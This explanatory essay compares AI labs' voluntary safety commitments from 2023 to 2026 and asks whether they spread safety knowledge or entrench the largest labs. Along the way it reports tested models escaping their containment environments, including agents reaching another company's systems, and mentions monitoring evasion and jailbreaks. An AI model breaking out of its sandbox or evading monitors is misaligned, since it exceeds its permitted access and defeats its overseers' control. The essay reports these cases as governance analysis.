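# Voluntary safety commitments by AI labs and the concentration of capability and capital

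## What the labs have promised, and what concentration means

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and report on their most capable models. No law requires companies to make them, and breaking one carries no penalty of its own. Seven companies gave the first large set to the Biden administration in July 2023. Companies made more commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, at Donald Trump's White House in September 2026 and at Buckingham Palace in December 2026.

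Some of the same companies have meanwhile become enormous. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the day of the September agreement, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Observers disagree about how the promises affect this concentration of money and capability. Some expect them to spread safety knowledge and restrain the leading companies. Others expect them to entrench those companies, or think that concentration needs different remedies.

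A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models. Britain announced the first one shortly before it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At that summit, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American counterpart within NIST, the government's standards agency, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. The two bodies are now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Non-governmental groups that do similar work, such as METR, are usually called outside evaluators.

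The British institute depended from the start on access that companies chose to give. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Its aims include promoting safety research and building a public library of resources on standards and evaluation, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Under the founding statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, members must develop and deploy frontier models, which the founders defined as models that exceed the capabilities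 of the most advanced existing ones. Groups that don't, such as university researchers working on safety testing, can collaborate with the Forum but can't join it.

### The eight White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023, a government fact sheet copied in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

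The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies' first promise was to have both staff and independent experts red-team their models, which means attacking them to find failures. The testers should check whether a model can help with hacking or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it can control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it poses social risks such as discrimination. The second promise was to work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and each company would set up or join a forum for this.

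Two promises about security came next. Companies would guard the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters, which are in effect the model itself) as core intellectual property. They would also reward outsiders who find flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes. The last four promises concern trust:

- marking AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them
- publishing a report on each significant new public release
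- doing research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- building systems that help with large problems such as climate change and cancer, and supporting the training of students and workers

The sixth promise, on public reports, involves the most disclosure. A report should include the safety evaluations the company ran, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. A lab that keeps both this promise and the one about weights will publish how its model behaved in testing but keep the weights secure. The information-sharing clause is also weaker than it first appears. The forum "can facilitate" an exchange about advances in frontier capabilities, but no company has to tell a rival how it trained its models.

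The scope clause that determines which models these commitments cover has two versions. In July 2023 the companies limited their model-specific promises to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at each company's own best model instead. If a company well behind GPT-4 trained its best model yet, but the model still fell short of GPT-4, the September wording would require a report on it and the July wording would not.

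The word "current" in the July clause is also ambiguous. If it means current as of July 2023, the clause covers nearly every leading model since. If it means current at the time of each release, a lab in second place can release a very capable system without being bound by the clause, because a stronger one is already on the market. On either reading, the promises to test and report apply to public releases, so they don't cover models that a lab uses only in-house.

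The September text also added that the companies would test and share information in ways consistent with privacy law, regulation and their contractual obligations, so a contract with a customer or supplier can limit what a company shares. Both groups of companies meant their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described the July set as a first step toward binding obligations.

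### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original companies. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The list was far more international than the White House one. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025. According to MLex (2025), the new companies were Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

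The companies reaffirmed the 2023 promises in a single long sentence and then added something new. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first five of the eight numbered paragraphs describe how such a policy should work:

1. The lab assesses the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
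2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and monitors how close the model is to them.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk under those thresholds.
4. It lays down in advance what it will do if a model reaches one.
5. It keeps investing in its ability to do all of this, and contributes to best practice and the science of risk assessment.

A sixth paragraph deals with internal responsibilities and resources, and the last two with openness toward outsiders.

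The fourth paragraph contains the only explicit promise in any of the four agreements to forgo a capability. "In the extreme", a company commits not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below a threshold. This is a real concession on paper, but the lab sets the threshold itself. It should do so with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company has the power to declare that a model has exceeded the threshold. Holding a model back also doesn't give anything to anyone else. It might narrow the gap between a cautious leader and its competitors, or let a less cautious rival take the lead.

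A lab may withhold information from publication if releasing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The lab should still share fuller details with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that government appoints, again "as appropriate". A safety institute could be such a body. "Home government" means the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so the British institute has no particular standing with an American lab under this clause. Labs should also consider external evaluations, including by governments, as appropriate, but they are not required to admit any evaluator.

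The Seoul companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. This definition covers a lab that catches up with the leader, which the July 2023 wording arguably did not, so the change benefits the public.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Infosecurity Magazine lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier sets of commitments, are not on the list. Before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models, during tests, reached beyond the environments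 meant to contain them.

Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control. The first is internal monitoring, during training and in use, of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. This layer pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and includes controls to stop the models from hacking into systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that separately assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

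The Accord appears to contain no duty to publish or to admit a public institute. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a report from the Indian news agency ANI, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduce most of the one-page text, and their quotations of its four layers agree almost word for word. In those passages, the findings go from the monitoring team and the auditor to the board and no further. The signatories expect the arrangement to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they don't promise to show the public any results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could presumably pick CAISI as its evaluator if CAISI were willing, but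 it could also pick a private firm and keep the report to itself.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to write the four layers into law over time, and Amodei told reporters that the document was only "a start", as Basu reported. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing Semafor, reported on 4 December that the White House's AI task force and the companies had agreed on deadlines. The internal teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators should be in place by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences for a company that misses a deadline are unknown.

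### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September 2026. Confidential talks followed under the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations. The foundation published ten principles on 4 December at a reception in Buckingham Palace. Representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia attended, according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

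Sources disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them "signatories" and refers to the signing of the principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which also draws on the BBC, reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none has formally signed. The second account is more likely, and "signatories" could be shorthand for companies that agreed. Royal sources told the Press Association that the companies' part in the drafting and their presence at the reception show voluntary support. If the companies had signed, the sources would have had little need to cite their attendance. Ditchley's launch statement, as printed by IT-Online (2026), describes the discussions and the aims but mentions no signatures. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026)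 likewise says only that the guidelines were "developed with" the companies.

Two of the ten principles bear directly on concentration. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern". The other, in the words of the launch statement, calls for "the benefits and burdens of AI to be shared fairly". Neither includes a number, a recipient or a date. Another principle reserves certain decisions for humans, including decisions to kill, to convict, and to deny someone care or liberty. It limits what companies and governments may delegate to machines but doesn't specify which people should decide. The document also calls for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, self-replicating AI, and attacks on critical systems. Freedom Bunker notes that the principles come with no enforcement and no reporting requirement, and Ditchley states that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory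 system.

### The four texts side by side

| Agreement | Share research? | Publish results? | Admit a safety institute? | Give up capability, compute or money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 (16 companies) | Partly: safety practices and information on risks, through a forum | Yes: a report with each significant public release within scope | No: outside experts test, but the companies choose them | No transfer to rivals; unspecified support for research, education and training |
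| Seoul commitments, 2024 (20 companies) | Partly: information sharing and contributions to best practice | Yes: a safety framework and news of how the lab applies it, with exceptions | Optional: evaluation by governments and fuller disclosure to them "as appropriate" | Only in the extreme: no model whose risk stays above the lab's own threshold |
| White House Accord, 2026 (6 companies) | Partly: regular meetings on standards and best practices | No duty found | No duty found; an independent auditor or evaluator instead | No |
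| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 (supporters, no signatories) | No specific duty | No reporting requirement | No specific duty | No specific duty; a general call to share benefits and burdens fairly |

The last column is nearly empty. The companies have promised to explain themselves, to accept some checking and, in one case, to hold back a model they judge too dangerous. They have not promised to give a competitor or the public a model, a share of their chips or a stated sum of money. The publication column doesn't fill up over time either, since the most recent signed text commits companies to less disclosure than the first. The Accord doesn't cancel the older promises, though. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in all of the first three texts, and under the 2023 text they are still committed to publishing reports on their major releases unless regulation now covers the same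 ground.

### Four things that can be concentrated

Concentration here means the degree to which a few organisations hold what matters in AI. At least four things matter, and they don't always become more or less concentrated together.

Capability is what a company's models can do. It is concentrated when only two or three labs can build a system that performs some valuable or dangerous task. It spreads when other labs catch up or when someone releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

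Compute is the chips and computing time that companies need to train, study and run models. A lab may own its chips or rent them. Nvidia is a slightly unusual signatory of the Accord because its position in AI rests mainly on selling chips to the companies that train the leading models. An open-weight release does little to widen access to compute, since a small lab that downloads a strong model still needs hardware to run it at scale, and far more to train the next one.

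Capital is the money, from investors or customers, that pays for chips, electricity and researchers. The valuations Basu reported are one rough sign of where it goes. A company can raise money from millions of small shareholders and still leave control with a few executives, so decisions need a separate heading.

Decisions are the choices about what to train, what to release, whom to serve and when to stop. They can be more concentrated than anything else on the list, because a single chief executive or board may make them for a company whose models serve a large part of the world. Outside control, such as a regulator's power to veto a release, can spread decisions without redistributing chips or money. Of the four agreements, the Accord comes closest to addressing decisions, because it has an independent board committee oversee the safety controls, though the committee is still part of the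 company.

### Putting a number on it

Economists and competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. The calculation takes each company's percentage share of a market, squares it and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum. Ten companies of equal size score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market with one large company and many small ones scores higher than a market with the same number of companies of equal size.

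In a hypothetical market, four labs hold shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The squares of these shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an HHI of 3,000. If all four labs publish their safety tests in full, outsiders learn a good deal, perhaps enough to avoid a dangerous product. But publishing the tests does not itself change any lab's share, so the HHI is still 3,000.

Suppose instead that a fifth lab enters and takes 10 percentage points from the other four in proportion to their size. The four then hold 36, 27, 18 and 9 per cent, and the newcomer holds 10. The squares of these shares are 1,296, 729, 324, 81 and 100, so the index falls to 2,530.

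Under the Merger Guidelines that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A merger that adds more than 100 points in such a market is presumed harmful, though the companies may try to rebut the presumption. In the four-lab market, a merger of the two smallest would add 2 × 20 × 10, or 400 points. The guidelines deal with mergers, so a lab that grows to 40 per cent of the market by selling better models does not breach them.

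In the invented market, if the fifth lab keeps taking share from the others in proportion to their size, the index falls to a minimum of about 2,308, when the newcomer holds roughly 23 per cent. It then rises again because of the newcomer's own size. No single entrant of this kind can therefore bring the index under 1,800, but three entrants with 10 per cent each would bring it just under, to 1,770.

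The HHI has limits that matter for AI. It needs shares of a total, so it suits revenue, spending or chips, but capability has no natural total. A model that answers 80 per cent of a test's questions doesn't have an 80 per cent share of capability. The gap between the best model and its competitors, or the number of labs within a certain distance of the lead, is a better measure of how concentrated capability is. The index is hard to apply to decisions for a similar reason. The result also depends on how the market is defined, since a lab with a tenth of all AI revenue may have half the revenue from one kind of customer. And the basic calculation treats two companies as independent even if one has a large stake in the other.

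Publishing safety tests could still affect market shares. A fifth lab that can read its rivals' test methods has less to work out for itself and might reach customers sooner. But if customers come to expect every supplier to have an outside auditor and a board committee, the cost of both will be a heavier burden for a lab with 10 per cent of the market than for one with 40 per cent.

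## The case that the commitments spread knowledge and check the leaders

The best-known defenders of voluntary commitments run the companies that make them. On 14 September 2026, about two weeks before the White House Accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that AI progress could go very badly in two ways. People could lose control of the future to AI, or the world could end up with "too much concentration of power", for example if one company used an extraordinarily powerful system to press its worldview on everyone else. He added that a single country or lab could gain too much power, and that avoiding both loss of control and concentration of power requires "a narrow middle path". ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) quotes the post.

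The post is about power and doesn't mention market share. Altman came closer to discussing monopoly on 3 September, in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). "We do not want to be the only company," he said, adding that OpenAI did not want to take all the value for itself. In *Our principles*, OpenAI likewise promises to resist AI's potential to consolidate power "in the hands of the few". Such statements are easy to make, and on their own they give outsiders no way to hold the company to them.

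A remedy for one danger of AI can worsen another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of advanced AI could go wrong, describes a conflict between control and distribution. Some risks are reasons to restrict access to frontier models, open-source models and information about AI research, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason to spread AI widely and develop it more transparently. Shared safety work is attractive because it seems to help with both kinds of risk. It can teach more people how to keep AI under control without giving any of them a dangerous model.

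### Free methods save others the cost of discovery

OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capability significantly, according to Altman's post. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a planned step. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards. Altman hopes other companies will "learn from our approaches" and propose their own. The argument behind that hope runs roughly as follows:

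1. Labs publish the safety methods they develop, as they have promised.
2. Rivals, universities and start-ups can use what the labs publish.
3. Without the publications, they would have to discover the methods themselves or do without.

*Conclusion:* the commitments make safety work cheaper for everyone outside the leading labs, so safety knowledge becomes less concentrated.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports this case with a comparison to aviation. He told reporters in Washington on 15 September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, he cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies "trying to help each other on safety". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* explains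 that competitors in aviation have worked together on safety standards for decades.

The comparison with airlines makes some sense. Airlines compete on routes and fares, but a crash can frighten everyone's passengers, so an airline loses little by warning its rivals about a faulty part. AI labs may have a similar reason to share warnings, since one lab's accident may affect the others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in training got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) recounts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited that incident as a reason to slow the whole industry down.

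But aviation also has a regulator that can ground aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei's June 2026 essay called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and for a government agency, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Airlines share safety lessons under compulsory inspection, so it is hard to tell from their record how much they would share without it.

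A better reason to think that sharing helps is that many models may have the same weaknesses, a point made in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. Attackers can reuse a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) on other companies' models, so a lab that reports one directly helps its competitors. Such reports probably help most where a small company can't afford a large team of testers, and a start-up doesn't need thousands of chips to fix a weakness that someone else has found. However, the California report says that AI still lacks the infrastructure to pass these warnings to everyone they affect.

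The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that outsiders can use what the labs share. A method that is free to read may still be expensive to apply. Google can adopt OpenAI's approach to safety cases for large training runs, but a university that will never do such a run can do little more than study it. Outsiders also benefit more when the shared material is detailed. Working test code might save a small team months, while advice to monitor models closely saves little effort. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes work to turn broad commitments into practices that others can validate, and then to make those practices work across organisations.

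Who receives the information also matters. The Frontier Model Forum admits only developers of frontier models, so a warning shared only among its members saves the leaders some work and may never reach a university.

Companies have plenty to copy from one another. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. It found that 82 of the indicators were each met by at least one developer, but no developer met more than 54. It recommended that companies look to their competitors' practices for examples. This is evidence about copying disclosure, which is easier than copying safety research. Neither the Index nor Altman or Lehane estimates how much a rival or start-up saves.

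### Scrutiny limits what a company can do unobserved

A second argument for the commitments holds even if the leading labs stay as large as they are. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. If so, it matters a great deal whether anyone else can see those choices and object to them.

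1. A powerful lab can do serious harm through decisions that outsiders don't know about, such as training a system it can't control or hiding a bad test result.
2. Outside testing and disclosure reveal those decisions.
3. People who learn about them can make the lab stop or change course.

*Conclusion:* the commitments limit a lab's power even if it keeps all its customers, chips and money.

The HHI cannot test this conclusion because it is calculated from market shares, and the conclusion is about labs' decisions. If a lab delays a release because an auditor found that the model evades monitoring, and no customers switch, the index doesn't change. A better test would be a record of how often labs delayed, changed or cancelled something after outsiders found a problem, and how often they went ahead anyway.

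Bommasani and Singer's team cite the history of industries that concealed harm they knew they were causing. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, yet the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The team argue that independent risk assessment could have given decision-makers the evidence for a better response. They see a similar imbalance in AI, because frontier labs know more than anyone else about what their models can do.

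The tobacco case also shows the importance of the third premise, that those who look inside can act on what they see. Strong outside evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link in 1964. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets, and the companies lobbied against anything stronger. They began to pay on a large scale only after a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, which cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. For more than three decades, people knew that smoking was linked to lung cancer but could not make the companies bear the cost. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call transparency necessary but insufficient.

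The second premise isn't secure either, since a company that writes its own safety reports can leave things out. Amodei has admitted this about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball's (2026) newsletter essay, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes that sentence as proof that a long report isn't necessarily complete. To address this, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company, where they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic has promised evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same (Hindustan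 Times, *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*).

The timing of disclosure also matters. Altman acknowledged in his posts that the labs' older safety policies focused on releasing finished models, not on what happens during development. A report on release day would have come too late for Hugging Face. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposes requiring companies to send prompt written notice when their models, during development or evaluation, get past another organisation's security and reach its protected systems or data. This kind of disclosure fits the argument well because it reaches the victim, which has a reason to act and can repair its defences, complain publicly or go to court.

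Lehane writes that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, and that a serious public framework should "reduce, not increase, the concentration of power". In his account, democratically accountable standards and independent verification would replace private rule-making, and the industry's own standards would complement the law. He doesn't claim that voluntary disclosure is enough, and Amodei went further in June by asking for an agency that could block a release. The view is most persuasive when limited to the claim that voluntary access lets outsiders learn what to look for before a law gives them the power to act on it.

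It also matters who chooses the evaluators. Infobae reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported slowing AI development on the condition that no handful of organisations could control the mechanism. He wanted broad representation of countries, fields and academia. His condition points to a weakness, since a lab that picks, pays and can dismiss its evaluator has considerable power over what the evaluator says.

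### Comparable information could reward safer companies

The academics who measure the labs' openness add an argument about markets. Transparency is vital for "accountability, competition, and collective understanding", according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, say that it is necessary to "promote competition". Both state the link to competition as a starting point and don't test it. The reasoning, put together from the Index and the California report, is this:

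1. Labs publish information in a form that allows people to compare them.
2. Customers, regulators and competitors understand the information and care about it.
3. They can act on it, by changing supplier, bargaining for better terms or opening an investigation.

Labs therefore have to compete on safety and openness as well as capability, and a smaller company with a good record can win business.

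Cloud providers and companies that license models have the most obvious leverage. The first edition of the Index urged them to press for openness when choosing a developer and negotiating the contract, because they bring developers users and revenue. Bommasani and colleagues expect verified disclosure to create a "race to the top", because a lab that departs from good practice would stand out and attract more scrutiny. Disclosure could also help regulators, who need to know about a deal before they can object to it. The California report gives the example of training data that its owner licenses exclusively to one developer, which can harm competition.

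Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Alexander Wan worked on both the 2025 Index and the California report, so the two sources are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The California report is mainly about how governments should design disclosure rules. Its reasoning applies to voluntary commitments only if companies publish as much without a law as they would with one.

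That makes the first premise, that labs do what they promise, more important here than in the other two arguments. One lab's paper can help a start-up even if no other lab publishes anything, but a buyer comparing four suppliers needs information from all four, in roughly the same format. If two labs publish impressive safety results from different tests, a customer can't tell from them which model is safer. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposes that developers publish structured reports, based on the Index's 100 indicators, at regular intervals.

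Even identical tests may not allow a reliable comparison between models. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model can score well on a test because its training data included the questions.

Some evidence suggests that customers push companies to be more open. In the 2025 Index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers or to both. Large customers may be asking hard questions before they sign, although the pattern could have other causes. The evidence on the leading labs is less encouraging, since all five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid ranking very low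 but have little incentive to stand out. If so, the market discourages conspicuous secrecy but does little to reward openness beyond that.

The HHI could test part of this argument, since market shares change when customers switch suppliers. The index would fall if buyers left the largest lab for a smaller and more open one, but it would rise if the largest lab could afford the best reports and won customers with them. Labs might also compete harder on safety while their shares stayed the same, which the index would not measure.

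Customers' power to switch also depends on how many good alternatives they have. A company that needs ordinary document summaries can choose among many suppliers and reject those with poor safety records. A company that needs the strongest model available for difficult research may have only two or three to choose from, and will probably accept a thin safety report to get the best model. Customers who compare safety records are therefore likely to put the least pressure on labs where capability is most concentrated.

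## The case that the commitments protect the leaders

Regulators and smaller AI companies have accused the leading labs of using safety to protect their position. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law. On 15 September 2026 he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and named no company, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for such an exemption days before. Ferguson said he was suspicious because the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to a longer version of the same story in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust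 exemptions*.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, went further in a blog post of 13 September, accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. He wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, so he has an interest of his own. Cohere also joined the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, which suggests that he doesn't object to every voluntary promise.

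Gomez praised Donald Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord and said that AI firms should police themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster". Other critics noted that the signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so signing required little of them. These critics added that the future legislation suggested in the Accord could legally require every firm to adopt the signatories' existing practices.

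These critics fear that small companies will struggle with the cost of compliance, that the leaders will write the rules, and that rivals who meet regularly will end up agreeing to compete less.

### What an audit costs a small company

Much of the cost of a safety programme is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. An auditor has to check that a model's monitoring works whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. These fixed costs are a heavier burden for smaller companies.

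Suppose an audit programme costs $20 million a year (all figures here are invented). That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion, and 20 per cent for a company that takes in $100 million. If the smaller company earns a profit of 15 cents on each dollar of sales, the programme would turn that profit into a loss, while barely affecting the larger lab's finances.

In the earlier hypothetical market, four labs with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent gave a concentration of 3,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. If audit costs drive out the smallest lab and its customers move to the other three in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 3,580.

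Revenue may be the wrong measure, though, because young AI companies often live on investors' money. A start-up with $100 million in sales may have raised $2 billion, and the audit programme would take 1 per cent of that. If the start-up spends $500 million on training a model, the audit adds 4 per cent to the cost. Companies that train frontier models can therefore probably afford the audit. The cost argument is stronger for companies that never train one, such as a small firm that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals and has to meet a standard designed for Google.

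The usual reply is to exempt small companies. If the duties start at $500 million in revenue, the company with $100 million pays nothing, and a company just over the threshold pays 4 per cent of its revenue. Some state laws already have thresholds of this kind. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a 269-page federal draft that would require only the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

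A threshold removes most of the problem but creates a smaller one for companies just below it. A company with $499 million in revenue would have to pay $20 million if its sales grew by $2 million, which gives it a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger rival. Lawmakers could soften this by phasing in the duties.

What the threshold measures also matters. The safety provisions of the federal draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would base a company's obligations on what its systems can do (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. A capability test makes sense for safety, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it comes from a small lab. But a small lab that has just caught up with the leaders is the challenger that matters most for competition, and this test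 would make it bear the full cost of compliance. A law could combine the two approaches, for example by covering every highly capable model and helping small developers pay for the audits.

Size thresholds in a law also can't help a company whose customers set the requirement. A voluntary commitment imposes costs on a company that hasn't signed it only when a hospital, an insurer or a government department requires every supplier to have the same paperwork as the signatories. These buyers may make no allowance for a supplier's size.

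### When the leaders help write the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. Most people with experience testing frontier models work for, or closely with, the labs that train them, so officials naturally ask them what a good rule would look like. They describe what their own companies do. The resulting safety standard may be reasonable, but it will still suit some companies better than others.

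The Trump administration followed roughly this course in the summer of 2026. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House was reportedly in advanced talks with frontier companies at the start of July about voluntary standards for new releases. By 27 July it had reportedly shared a draft with the labs, which were giving feedback, but no draft was public by the end of the month, so smaller developers had no text to comment on. This is better evidence for the critics than anything in the Accord, because it shows unequal access to the drafting and not just a motive for seeking it.

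Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a federal bill that Anthropic also drafted and circulated privately. To stop a model's training under the bill, the commerce secretary would have to sign off on a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and prove that no milder measure would work. Any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The bill would also bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

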